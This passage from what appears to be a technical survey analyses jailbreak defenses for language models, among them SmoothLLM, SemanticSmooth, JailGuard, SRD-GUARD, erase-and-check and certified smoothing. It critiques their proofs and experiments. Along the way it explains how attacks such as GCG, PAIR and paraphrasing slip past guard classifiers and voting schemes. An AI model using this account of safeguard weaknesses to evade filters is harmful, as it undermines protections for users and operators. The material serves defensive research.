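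When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna-13B directly, back-translation stopped 56 percent of attacks, compared with 4 percent for a single paraphrase and 2 percent for SmoothLLM. These figures overstate how well all three defenses worked, because GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 for harm and any rating below 10 counted as a successful defense. This lenient scoring is a less likely explanation for the gap between back-translation and the other two.

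### Scoring the prompt with a guard classifier

A vote on refusals relies on the protected model's refusal training. The alternative is to score the rewrites with a guard classifier, a separate model trained to rate text for harm, and decide from the scores.

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this in *RigorLLM* by averaging. Their system adds a fixed protective suffix to the prompt, giving s₀, and has a language model write m paraphrases and summaries of it, s₁ to sₘ. Two classifiers then assign each version a probability for every category of harm. One compares the text with its nearest neighbors among labeled examples (KNN), and the other is a guard model such as Llama Guard. The combined probabilities are

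p(s) = (1/(m+1)) Σ [w · q_KNN(sᵢ) + (1 − w) · q_guard(sᵢ)], summed over i = 0 to m,

where w sets the weight of the first classifier. The system flags the prompt if the probabilities of the harmful categories add up to more than a threshold p₀. (The paper prints 1/m in front of a sum of m + 1 terms. That must be a slip, because the probabilities would then total more than one.) Yuan and colleagues report that RigorLLM detected all the harmful prompts in their test with adversarial strings, but they credit much of its robustness to the nearest-neighbor classifier. How much the averaging over paraphrases adds is unclear.

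Averaging may not be the right choice. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models on paraphrases of the same response. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which classified the second refusal as unsafe. The errors were also lopsided. Of the responses that the larger Llama Guard model had confidently scored as unsafe, half had at least one paraphrase that it labeled safe. Of those it had confidently scored as safe, only 0.25 percent had a paraphrase that it labeled unsafe. The unsafe groups were probably small, as round values such as 50, 60 and 75 percent suggest, and the study tested responses, not prompts. If the pattern holds for prompts, though, paraphrasing a harmful text mostly produces versions that look safer, and their average harm score will be too low.

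Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give all paraphrases of a text the same score. They found that using the mean or median as the common target pushed scores toward "safe" and reduced accuracy on a standard test. They instead adjust the target for outliers. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is low, around the 25th percentile; if a few score much less safe, it is high, around the 75th. This makes sense for training on texts that mean the same thing, but it would be a poor voting rule for jailbreaks, where the one alarming rewrite may be the only one that shows what the attacker wants.

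A newer system gives that one rewrite the deciding vote. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, have a language model write five versions of the prompt and four others score each version from 0 to 10. The rewriter has unusual instructions. It must state the user's goal as directly as possible and may drop role-play, fictional settings or claims of good purpose that only wrap the request, but it must not invent a new goal or soften a harmful one. With S₀ as the average score of the original and S₁ to S₅ as those of the rewrites, the rules are:

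- If any of the six scores is 6 or more, block the request.
- If all six are below 3, pass on the original prompt unchanged.
- Otherwise calculate Δ = (S₁ + ... + S₅)/5 − S₀. If Δ is positive, send the highest-scoring rewrite to the model with a safety warning. If not, send the original with a warning.

The system averages over scorers to cancel out their individual quirks, but takes the maximum over rewrites. Δ measures whether a plainer wording looks worse than the original, which would suggest that the context was hiding something.

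The approach does not rely on the protected model, except in the middle zone. It stopped an average of 91 percent of attacks across three kinds on a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed, where a vote on refusals would have almost no refusals to count. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, it stopped all of them. In the middle zone, sending the most harmful version makes sense if a well-trained model is likely to refuse it, but an uncensored model would receive a clearer request than the attacker wrote.

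Rewriting can also make harmful requests harder for a guard model to detect. *Blind, Not Weak* tested this with harmful requests drawn as images. The guard model WildGuard blocked 92 percent of them when it read an exact transcription, but only 42 percent when it read a paraphrase of the transcription. Asking for the plain request behind the text raised the rate to about 69 percent. The paraphrases kept only 25 percent of the important words from the original request, compared with 80 percent in the transcriptions, so they had probably dropped the words that triggered the guard. A stricter setup in the same study checked both the text and the request decoded from it, and blocked the input if either looked harmful. Fewer attacks succeeded, but most of the guards refused 83 to 91 percent of harmless borderline requests.

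Smoothing can also protect safety classifiers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applies random noise to the inputs of LLaVA-Guard, which classifies images with text. Randomly replacing words throughout the prompt reduced the classifier's accuracy, since this can change the prompt's meaning.

### Measuring disagreement

JailGuard, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, looks at how much the responses differ. The assumption is that a small change often breaks an attack but hardly affects an honest request, so an attack's copies should produce a mixture of refusals and answers. The defense makes eight altered copies, by default with a mix of three alteration methods, and collects the responses. It turns each response into a list of numbers and calculates the similarity s(i,k) between every pair. Then it describes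 each response by its similarities to the whole group, rescaled to add up to one:

Q_i(k) = s(i,k) / Σ s(i,k′), summed over all k′.

The difference between responses i and j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D(i,j) = Σ Q_i(k) log(Q_i(k)/Q_j(k)), summed over all k.

JailGuard flags the prompt if any pair of responses reaches the threshold. The threshold for text on GPT-3.5 is 0.02, and two example attacks scored 1.12 and 0.22. JailGuard also flags prompts that the model refuses every time, even though the responses then agree perfectly.

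JailGuard catches attacks that a refusal judge misses because it looks for differences between responses rather than refusals. For example, a prompt injection can hide instructions in a document so that a hiring assistant approves a candidate. Neither the normal nor the manipulated response is a refusal, but the two differ. On a collection of 15 attack types against text and image models, JailGuard classified 86 percent of text inputs correctly.

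It misses attacks that survive every alteration, because all eight copies then get similar harmful answers, and an honest request also produces similar answers. Open-ended harmless requests can produce quite different answers, so the threshold has to allow for ordinary variety, which depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each system. The reimplementation in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) lists the original thresholds as its defaults.

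### Majority, any refusal, or an average

A majority vote ignores a minority of refusals, which keeps a few refusals from blocking a harmless prompt but can discard the best evidence of an attack. In the investigator example from Ji and colleagues, Vicuna refused two of the seven rewrites, so the uniform ensemble nearly always answers, while a defense that refuses after any single refusal would nearly always block the attack.

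An operator can require any number of refusals, and the two rules are the lowest and highest settings. The table compares three settings for ten copies, treating the copies as independent. In this comparison, the model refuses rewritten copies of the harmless prompt 5 percent of the time.

| Refusals needed | Investigator attack (α = 2/7) stopped | Harmless prompt (α = 0.05) refused |
|---|---|---|
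| 1 of 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 58% | 1% |
| 6 of 10 | 4% | under 0.01% |

For this pair of prompts, requiring three refusals looks much better than requiring a majority. Other settings would be better for other attacks and harmless prompts, and an attack that never triggers a refusal gets through at every setting. Back-translation is at the strict end of the scale, since a refusal of either the original or the guessed request is enough to block the prompt. It limits false refusals by making only one guess.

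Scores carry more information than votes. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which classifies ordinary text by rewriting it several times, describes both averaging probabilities and voting as standard. The choice matters when the copies disagree. If one rewrite scores 0.9 for harm and four score 0.3, only one of the five exceeds a cutoff of 0.5, so the prompt passes a majority vote. The maximum score is 0.9 and the average is 0.42, which a cautious operator could still block by lowering the threshold. If all five score 0.45, the vote to accept is unanimous, even though the average is higher than before. Averaging therefore gives more weight to moderate scores shared by all the copies, while taking the maximum catches a single high score but lets one scoring error block a harmless prompt.

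### What the user receives

The defenses also differ in what they return once they have decided.

| Defense | If the request passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticSmooth | an answer to a random rewrite from the majority | the model's refusal of a rewrite |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | an answer to the "original question" | the model's refusal of a repaired copy |
| RESTA | a voted opening, then a continuation from the original prompt | the same procedure; the opening is a refusal |
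| Back-translation | the original response | a fixed message |
| SRD-GUARD | an answer to the original or to the highest-scoring rewrite | a block |

Answering the original prompt spares honest users the errors that rewriting introduces, but if the defense wrongly accepts an attack, the model responds to the attack's original wording. Back-translation limits this risk because it tests the same response that it returns. A smaller advantage comes from using a fixed refusal, which Wang and colleagues chose so that an attacker learns nothing from the text. A model's refusal of a rewritten prompt may reveal how the rewriter changed it.

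In Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, Lin and colleagues write the response to an accepted request as LLM(G), where G is the attacker's underlying request before any attack is applied. But a deployed defense receives only the finished attack P, and no step of the algorithm recovers G from it. Presumably the model answers P, in which case a wrong vote gives the attacker another attempt with the original jailbreak. If the experiments used G instead, a wrong vote would often have done no harm, since the model would usually refuse the bare request, and attack success rates based on the final response would be too low.

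The paper links to no code that could settle this, but its results on harmless requests provide some evidence. Vicuna followed 38.1 percent of the test instructions without a defense and 30.5 percent with the uniform version of Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. If every accepted request got an answer to its original wording, the defense must have wrongly refused about a fifth of these harmless writing tasks to cause such a drop. It seems more likely that at least this experiment scored answers to the repaired copies, as SemanticSmooth would return, rather than the output that the paper's formula describes.

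## What a majority vote can and cannot guarantee

A vote over several rewrites makes a defense more consistent but not necessarily more correct, because it amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely. The result depends on α, the probability that the model refuses a single rewritten copy of the prompt. Guaranteeing protection against jailbreaks therefore requires showing that α is high enough even for attacks nobody has seen yet. A few smoothing methods can provide this guarantee for narrow kinds of attack, but semantic smoothing can't.

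### Voting on a single prompt

For one fixed prompt, the copies are independent draws from the same random process, and each leads to a refusal with the same probability α. The number of refusals X among N copies then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = t) = C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, a majority means three, four or five refusals. If α is 0.7, these have probabilities of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.17, so the vote refuses with probability 0.84. If α is 0.4, the total is only 0.32. The table shows how often a majority refuses as the number of copies grows.

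| α | 1 copy | 5 copies | 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 98% |

An attack with α = 0.4 becomes more likely to succeed as the defender adds copies. At α = 0.7, five copies still let the attack through 16 percent of the time, which matters more if the attacker can resubmit it and get a new vote.

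The same effect helps the defender on harmless prompts. Suppose the model refuses 10 percent of the copies of a benign question. A majority vote over five copies refuses the question 0.9 percent of the time, while a rule that refuses after any single refusal does so 41 percent of the time. The stricter rule refuses more often as the number of copies grows, reaching 93 percent with 25 copies.

This arithmetic applies to one prompt at a time, not to an average over prompts. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of all the copies in a test set. If α is 0.7 for every attack, a vote over five copies stops 84 percent of attacks. But the average is also 70 percent if the model refuses every copy of 70 percent of the attacks and no copy of the others. Voting then stops 70 percent of attacks, however many copies the defender makes. *Breaking the Assumptions* found a pattern closer to this second case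 with semantic smoothing, so a calculation based on the average refusal rate can greatly overstate what a vote would add.

The votes are also not independent if the copies share a random choice. For example, panda-guard's "random" setting picks one transformation and applies it to every copy, so one bad pick can produce ten wrong votes.

### How high α has to be

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* presents a general theorem for smoothing defenses, including semantic smoothing. The theorem gives a value of α high enough that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the failure rate the operator will accept.

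The derivation is short. The number of refusals X averages αN. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, limits how often X falls well below its average:

P(X ≤ αN − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/N).

Lin and colleagues count ties as refusals, so the defense fails only if X is less than N/2. That is a shortfall of more than t = N(α − 1/2), and substituting this value gives

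P(the defense fails) ≤ exp(−2N(α − 1/2)²).

The right-hand side is at most ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(log(1/ε)/(2N)).

(The printed proof starts from a two-sided version of the inequality and loses a factor of 2 along the way. The one-sided version above gives the stated result directly.)

The condition on α is sufficient but not necessary, so Lin and colleagues are wrong to call the bound tight and to write that α is "required" to meet it. The exact binomial probabilities show how much the condition overstates the requirement for a 95 percent chance of refusal (ε = 0.05) when ties count as refusals.

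| Copies | α needed according to the bound | α actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.9996 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With ten copies, the usual number, an operator relying on the bound would reject a defense with α = 0.75, even though that defense would refuse 98 percent of the time. With fewer than six copies, the bound requires a probability above 1, so it gives no information. The exact binomial formula is quick to calculate, so there is little practical reason to use the bound.

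Lin and colleagues recommend two copies as a lightweight setting. In their test, GCG attacks succeeded 49.4 percent of the time without a defense (their figure for Llama-2), 0.5 to 1.0 percent with two copies, and 0 to 0.8 percent with ten. They conclude that the number of copies matters little. But a tie counts as a refusal, so with two copies a single refusal is enough to reject the prompt. A benign prompt with a 10 percent chance of refusal per copy would be refused 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent under the ten-copy vote. The experiment tested only attacks, so it could not have detected these extra refusals of benign prompts.

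### Whether more disruption means more refusals

The theorem starts from a known α, and an operator doesn't know α for the next attack. Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by treating α as a function of q, the percentage of the prompt that the defense changes. They assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq,

and call L the Lipschitz constant of α. If the model never refuses the unchanged attack, so that α(0) = 0, the bound becomes a minimum amount of disruption:

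q ≥ (1/(2L)) (1 + √((2/N) log(1/ε))).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.89/L. An operator could apparently turn up q until the guarantee holds.

A Lipschitz condition limits how fast a function can change. It gives α(q) ≤ α(0) + Lq, the opposite of the inequality the guarantee needs. If the model answers an attack however the defense changes it, then α(q) = 0 for every q, which satisfies every Lipschitz condition. The guarantee therefore depends on a separate assumption that refusals increase with q.

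The assumption is reasonable for some attacks. When Lin and colleagues increased q, both GCG and PAIR succeeded less often, but the drop was much smaller for PAIR. With 10 percent of the characters changed and ten copies, GCG's success rate fell from 95 percent to between 3 and 10 percent, depending on the kind of change, while PAIR's fell from 98 percent to between 72 and 78 percent. These figures appear to be for Vicuna, judging by the undefended rates. L therefore has to be measured for each attack and model, and a measurement on PAIR gives no lower limit for later attacks.

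Protection can also stop growing or decline. Adding more character noise eventually makes SmoothLLM less effective. On three of the six models in *Breaking the Assumptions*, attacks succeeded somewhat more often with semantic smoothing than without it.

Lin and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why repairing a damaged prompt helps. If an attack fails after k changes to a prompt of length M, and the repair makes Δ further changes, then random damage only has to make the other k − Δ, a fraction (k − Δ)/M of the prompt's length. But a repair can also undo changes. A spell checker that restores the attacker's original words would make Δ negative, because its many edits bring the damaged text closer to the attack.

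### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM's certificate makes its assumption about the attack explicit. Robey and colleagues consider a prompt made of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix. They call the suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. With k given, α is a matter of counting. If the prompt has m characters, of which m_S are in the suffix, and the defense picks M characters at random to replace, the chance of changing at least k characters in the suffix is

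α = Σ C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

(This leaves out a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. Robey and colleagues write M instead of m_S in the first term, apparently by mistake.) The binomial formula then converts α into the probability that the vote stops the attack.

The result is very sensitive to k. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, a defense that replaces 24 characters will change about ten in the suffix. If k is 6, α is 0.98 and a vote of ten copies practically always stops the attack. If k is 12, α drops to 0.25 and the vote stops it about 8 percent of the time. *Breaking the Assumptions* points out that a readable attack has no separate suffix and that k is probably larger than M. If so, the sum is empty, α is zero, and the certificate gives no guarantee.

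Even optimized suffixes don't fit the definition exactly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested GCG and PAIR attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, changing a growing number of characters. The success rate did not drop to zero at some k. It declined along a curve of the form

success rate after i changes ≈ ae⁻ᵇⁱ + c,

which levels off at c. An exponential makes sense if each change has the same independent chance of hitting a character the attack needs. PAIR's curve generally declined more slowly than GCG's and leveled off higher.

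They therefore relax the definition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. This ε applies to a single copy, whereas Lin and colleagues' ε applies to the whole vote. The new lower limit on α is the old sum multiplied by 1 − ε.

Their worked example is an organization that wants to stop 95 percent of GCG attacks on Llama-2 and sets ε to 0.05. The fitted curve for scattered replacements, 0.292e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, falls below 0.05 after 5.49 changes, so k is 6. For the prompt lengths above, they find that ten copies are typically enough. That is far more than the formula requires. α is at least 0.93, so two copies would already stop 99.5 percent of attacks if ties count as refusals, and ten would fail about once in 50,000 attempts.

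A failure rate of one in 50,000 is hard to believe for a defense tested on 500 harmful requests. The problem is again averaging, because ε is defined for a single suffix but the fitted curve averages over many. If 5 percent of suffixes survive any damage and the rest never do, the curve still gives ε = 0.05, but voting stops only 95 percent of attacks no matter how many copies are used. The true failure rate probably lies between one in 50,000 and 5 percent, and measuring α separately for each suffix would show where.

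The choice of noise also matters. When the defense overwrites one continuous patch instead of scattered characters, the fitted curve for GCG on Llama-2 declines more slowly and levels off at 4.3 percent. Reaching 5 percent would take 28 changed characters, more than the 24 the defense replaces, so the same organization would get no certificate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the parameters must be refitted for each combination of model, attack and noise. They also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and leave semantic transformations to future work.

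### Guarantees that don't depend on how the attack works

A defense can avoid assumptions about fragility by limiting how much text the attacker can add or change. Erase-and-check, a defense by Kumar and colleagues, does this without randomness or voting. As *Breaking the Assumptions* describes it, the defense deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

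If the attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defense catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request alone. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no attack, which was 92 percent for one filter and 99 percent for another.

A guarantee against at most d tokens added at the end covers only a narrow range of attacks. Other modes of the defense cover text added elsewhere, but the number of checks can grow quickly. Covering three tokens at the end takes four checks, while covering three tokens scattered anywhere in a 50-token prompt takes 20,876, one for each set of up to three tokens that might have been added. The guarantee also requires that the harmful request be recognizable once the added text is removed. A paraphrase attack rewords the request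 itself, so deleting tokens will not recover the blunt wording.

Randomized deletion can also cover changes to the request. Suppose an attacker turns a plain request x, which the model refuses, into x′. The defense makes random copies of both. If at most a share δ of the copies of x′ can differ from the copies of x, the refusal probabilities can't differ by more than that:

α(x′) ≥ α(x) − δ.

The long-run majority is safe if the right-hand side is above one half. The defender can measure α(x) and calculate δ from the type of noise, and needs to know nothing about the attack except its size. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images also depends on the overlap between noisy copies.

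If the defense deletes each token independently with probability p and the attacker replaces r tokens, all r replacements disappear from a copy with probability pʳ. What remains could equally have come from the original, so δ is 1 − pʳ. Deleting 90 percent of the tokens gives pʳ = 0.53 for six replacements, which is enough if the model refuses at least 97 percent of the copies of x. For seven replacements, pʳ is 0.48 and α(x) would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. This argument can therefore guarantee protection against at most six replaced words or word pieces when the defense deletes nine-tenths of the text.

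Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, developed this approach for text classifiers. Their certificate covers any combination of inserted, deleted and substituted tokens up to a total of r. Their main change is to delete more from long texts, using the rate

p = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where n is the length of the text and k sets the average number of tokens that survive. Above a certain length, about k tokens remain however long the text is. A film review of 1,000 words can lose most of them and still be recognizably negative, while one of 20 words can't. In tests on reviews, spam and unreliable news with the language model RoBERTa, the average certified number of edits was more than 50 percent higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

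Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to perhaps only five more edits. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so allowing one more edit in a text of a few hundred tokens multiplies the number of possible variants by roughly a million.

This guarantee is sound, but it comes from a setting very different from a chatbot's. The classifier was trained on text with most of its tokens missing, and each certificate used 4,000 random copies. The meaning of a request such as "explain how to remove a stain, not how to make one" also depends on individual words far more than the sentiment of a review does. Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

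### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS). CSS hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt, rather than paraphrasing it, and leaves the operator's instructions and the chat format intact. A version of Llama-3-8B, trained further to recognize harmful requests from partial text, classifies every copy, and the majority decides.

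The certificate is supposed to cover an attacker who changes up to r of the user's tokens. At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70 percent of those tokens, and Cheng and colleagues report that 73.5 percent of test prompts were certified against five changes. The median limit was eight changes, and the average in the GCG tests was 14.6.

The proof in the paper doesn't support these figures. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winning label's share of the votes to exceed the other label's by more than 1 − 2ρ. But the proof derives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ), which is correct and much stricter. With 70 percent of tokens kept, a single changed token is absent from only 30 percent of copies. The lead must then exceed 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, but it can't be greater than 1. So the proof gives no guarantee at this setting, even against one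 changed token.

An example from Cheng and colleagues shows why. A model behaves normally except that it answers whenever its input contains a certain trigger word. If the attacker puts that word into the prompt, it appears in 70 percent of the copies, so the attack wins the vote. A certificate meant to hold for any model has to account for this one.

Even the weaker condition couldn't have produced the reported averages, such as 14.6 changes. The experiments used 100,000 copies per prompt at 99.9 percent confidence. With those settings, the weaker condition would certify at most seven changes, even if the vote were unanimous.

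The correct condition does permit certificates when the defense hides many more tokens. If copies keep only 10 percent of the tokens, it allows at most six changes. But at that setting the model scored 34.2 percent on MMLU, a broad four-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 68.3 percent when copies kept 90 percent of the tokens. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Cheng and colleagues' measured attack success rates don't depend on the theorem and may still be valid, but as experimental results they don't provide a guarantee.

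| Method | Attacks covered | What has to be true | Certified figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | an added suffix | the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more characters change | in the example above, nearly 100% of attempts stopped for k = 6, 8% for k = 12 |
| (k, ε) version | an added suffix | after k changes, it works with probability at most ε | at least 95% stopped for k = 6, ε = 0.05 and ten copies |
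| Erase-and-check | up to d added tokens | the filter recognizes the plain request | 92% or 99% of harmful requests, depending on the filter |
| AdaptDel | up to r token edits, against text classifiers | the label is stable when most tokens are missing | average r over 50% higher than earlier methods |
| CSS | up to r changed tokens | the label is stable when some tokens are hidden | 73.5% of prompts for r = 5 claimed; none by the paper's own proof |

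### Why paraphrasing has no comparable certificate

Ji and colleagues claim no certificate for SemanticSmooth, and one would be hard to provide. A certificate has to define the set of attacks it covers. Changes to characters or tokens are easy to count, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two meanings. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses its meaning, while an investigator story can add several paragraphs and leave the underlying request the same. An operator could measure distance with a sentence encoder, but the certificate would then cover only prompts that the encoder scores as similar, and an attacker has no reason to stay within those limits. SAFER's guarantee for synonyms worked because a fixed table listed every permitted substitution.

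Even if researchers agreed on a distance, they would still need a limit on δ. With random deletion, they can calculate how much the copies of two similar prompts overlap, but with paraphrasing, a language model produces the copies, and no known calculation limits how much its output changes when the attacker changes a few words. A single word might cause it to refuse to paraphrase, or to follow the text instead of editing it. In the worst case, the two sets of copies have nothing in common, so δ is 1 and a high refusal rate on the plain request guarantees nothing about the refusal rate on the attack.

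A perfect rewriter would turn every version of a request into the same plain sentence, so all the copies would match and δ would be zero. But the guarantee would then depend entirely on the rewriter never failing, which is about as hard to prove as the original claim that the model never answers a harmful request.

The defender can estimate α for a prompt that has arrived by making more copies, but a few votes give only a rough estimate. *Breaking the Assumptions* calculates that, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, it takes at least six copies, all resulting in refusals, to establish that α is above one half. Ten refusals out of ten establish only that α is above 0.69. Hundreds of copies would give a much better estimate, but only for that prompt. If the defender found that α was 0.2, meaning that the model refuses the attack 20 percent of the time, the majority vote would still accept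 it.

Testing on random samples can give a weaker, statistical guarantee. If a defense stops all 100 attacks drawn at random from a large collection, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than 3 percent of the collection. This can be useful for known attacks in circulation. It doesn't extend to an attacker who searches for prompts that get through, because that attacker will use a prompt that works instead of picking one at random.

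### A proof that guardrails can always be passed

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) goes further and argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can be complete. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which established that a finite set of rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in 2026. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, said the result means that some prompt can always make an AI system ignore its guardrails.

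The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns the statement that every program that prints a certain forbidden prompt x is longer than n bits, where n is a large number. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for some x. If a checker could prove it for some x, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, then print x. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement for any x.

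Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The inference is weak because the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocks everything lets no attack through, so the conclusion can't be true of every guardrail. It needs at least the added condition that the system remains useful.

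*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) studies guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. If "dangerous" refers to what a program does, and some programs are dangerous and others aren't, no algorithm can be both sound and complete. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. These results are about programs, so they apply to prompts only by analogy.

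Vassilev's broader conclusion is still plausible for any chatbot that answers a wide range of questions, and few security researchers would find it surprising. But it concerns only whether a successful prompt exists. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct one, and that updating the guardrails with newly discovered attacks makes their task harder. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he describes the realistic goal as making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. For semantic smoothing, experiments have to measure how hard it is to find a prompt whose rewrites the model mostly answers.

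## Experiments with attacks written before the defense was added

Most measurements of semantic smoothing use transfer attacks, which replay prompts that worked on the undefended model. This takes little compute and tests every defense against the same attacks, but it also favors the defense.

### The main experiment

Ji and colleagues took harmful requests from two public collections, 50 from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. They used GCG, PAIR and PromptRS to turn them into jailbreaks for Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They added 50 DAN prompts and 50 handwritten jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for grading how useful a jailbroken answer is. Each model could write replies of up to 200 tokens, and GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as the judge, rated each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 10 (a full violation of safety rules). The rating instruction includes the reply but not the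 request, so the judge can't check whether the reply gives the attacker what they asked for.

The table shows attack success rates in percent, first without a defense and then with the policy ensemble, the version in which a small network picks the rewrites. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rate with the defense.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
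|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97.3 → 4.0 (2–8) | 91.3 → 1.3 (0–5) | 53.3 → 4.0 (2–8) |
| PAIR | 93.7 → 22.0 (16–29) | 83.3 → 27.3 (21–35) | 76.0 → 6.7 (4–12) |
| PromptRS | 94.7 → 28.7 (22–36) | 63.3 → 2.0 (1–6) | 85.3 → 5.3 (3–10) |
| DAN | 42.7 → 10.0 (4–21) | 15.3 → 2.7 (1–12) | 15.3 → 7.3 (3–18) |
| StrongREJECT | 36.7 → 8.0 (3–19) | 12.6 → 1.3 (0–9) | 10.7 → 3.3 (1–12) |

Ji and colleagues give no error bars for these figures and don't state how many times they ran each test. They probably repeated at least some tests and averaged the results, because some of the rates don't match a whole number of requests in a single run. A rate of 93.7 percent would be 140.5 requests out of 150, but it fits 281 out of 300, or two runs. Similarly, 42.7 percent of 50 DAN prompts isn't a whole number, but the rate fits 64 out of 150, which would mean three runs. Repetition evens out the randomness of the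 rewriting, but it doesn't make the set of requests any larger, so the ranges above count each request once.

Even with this uncertainty, the drop is far too large to be chance for the three automated attacks. But Llama-2 and GPT-3.5-turbo already refused most of the handwritten attacks, and 50 prompts are too few to measure the remaining improvement well. With the defense, GCG almost never succeeds on any of the three models, while PAIR still succeeds on about a fifth of requests on Vicuna and a quarter on Llama-2.

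### How much depends on the judge and the attack set

Ji and colleagues also scored the same experiment with StrongREJECT's method, in which GPT-4 checks whether a response is a refusal and how convincing and specific it is, then gives a score from 0 to 1. With the policy ensemble on Vicuna, PromptRS averaged 0.14, compared with 0.88 without a defense. If all other attacks scored 0, the 28.7 percent that GPT-3.5-turbo counted as successful averaged about 0.5. The corresponding figure without the defense is about 0.9. So some of the successful attacks seem to have produced fairly poor answers, perhaps because the rewriting had removed details.

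The two judges also disagree in ways that weak answers can't explain. One judge counted 15.3 percent of DAN attacks on undefended GPT-3.5-turbo as successful, but the other gave them an average score of 0.35, which requires at least 35 percent of the responses to score above zero. Both judges rank the defenses in a broadly similar order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

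The success rates without the defense are also uncertain, especially for Llama-2. PAIR succeeded on 83.3 percent of requests against undefended Llama-2 in the transfer experiment, but on only 19.3 percent when Ji and colleagues ran it directly against the same model for their appendix. They don't explain the gap. Hase and colleagues left PAIR and GCG out of their Llama-2 tests because the ready-made attack prompts in JailbreakBench reportedly succeeded only 0 and 3 percent of the time on that model. The transfer set may have come from a longer search, or the models may have run with different safety instructions. The fall from 83.3 to 27.3 percent comes from an unusually successful set of attacks, so it would be wrong to expect the same reduction elsewhere.

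The 2024 preprint used only the 50 AdvBench requests and tested AutoDAN instead of PromptRS. Most of its results are close to those in the conference version, but PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 92 to 28 percent in the preprint and from 76.0 to 6.7 percent in the conference version. The difference between 28 and 6.7 percent is more than three standard errors, so chance variation alone between the two sets of requests is unlikely to explain it. A separate test by Lin and colleagues found 24 percent, much closer to the preprint's figure.

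### Comparison with other defenses

Ji and colleagues compared SemanticSmooth with five existing defenses:

- SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10 percent of the characters changed.
- The single-paraphrase defense, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the paraphraser for every model.
- Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and asks the protected model whether any of 20 shortened versions is harmful.
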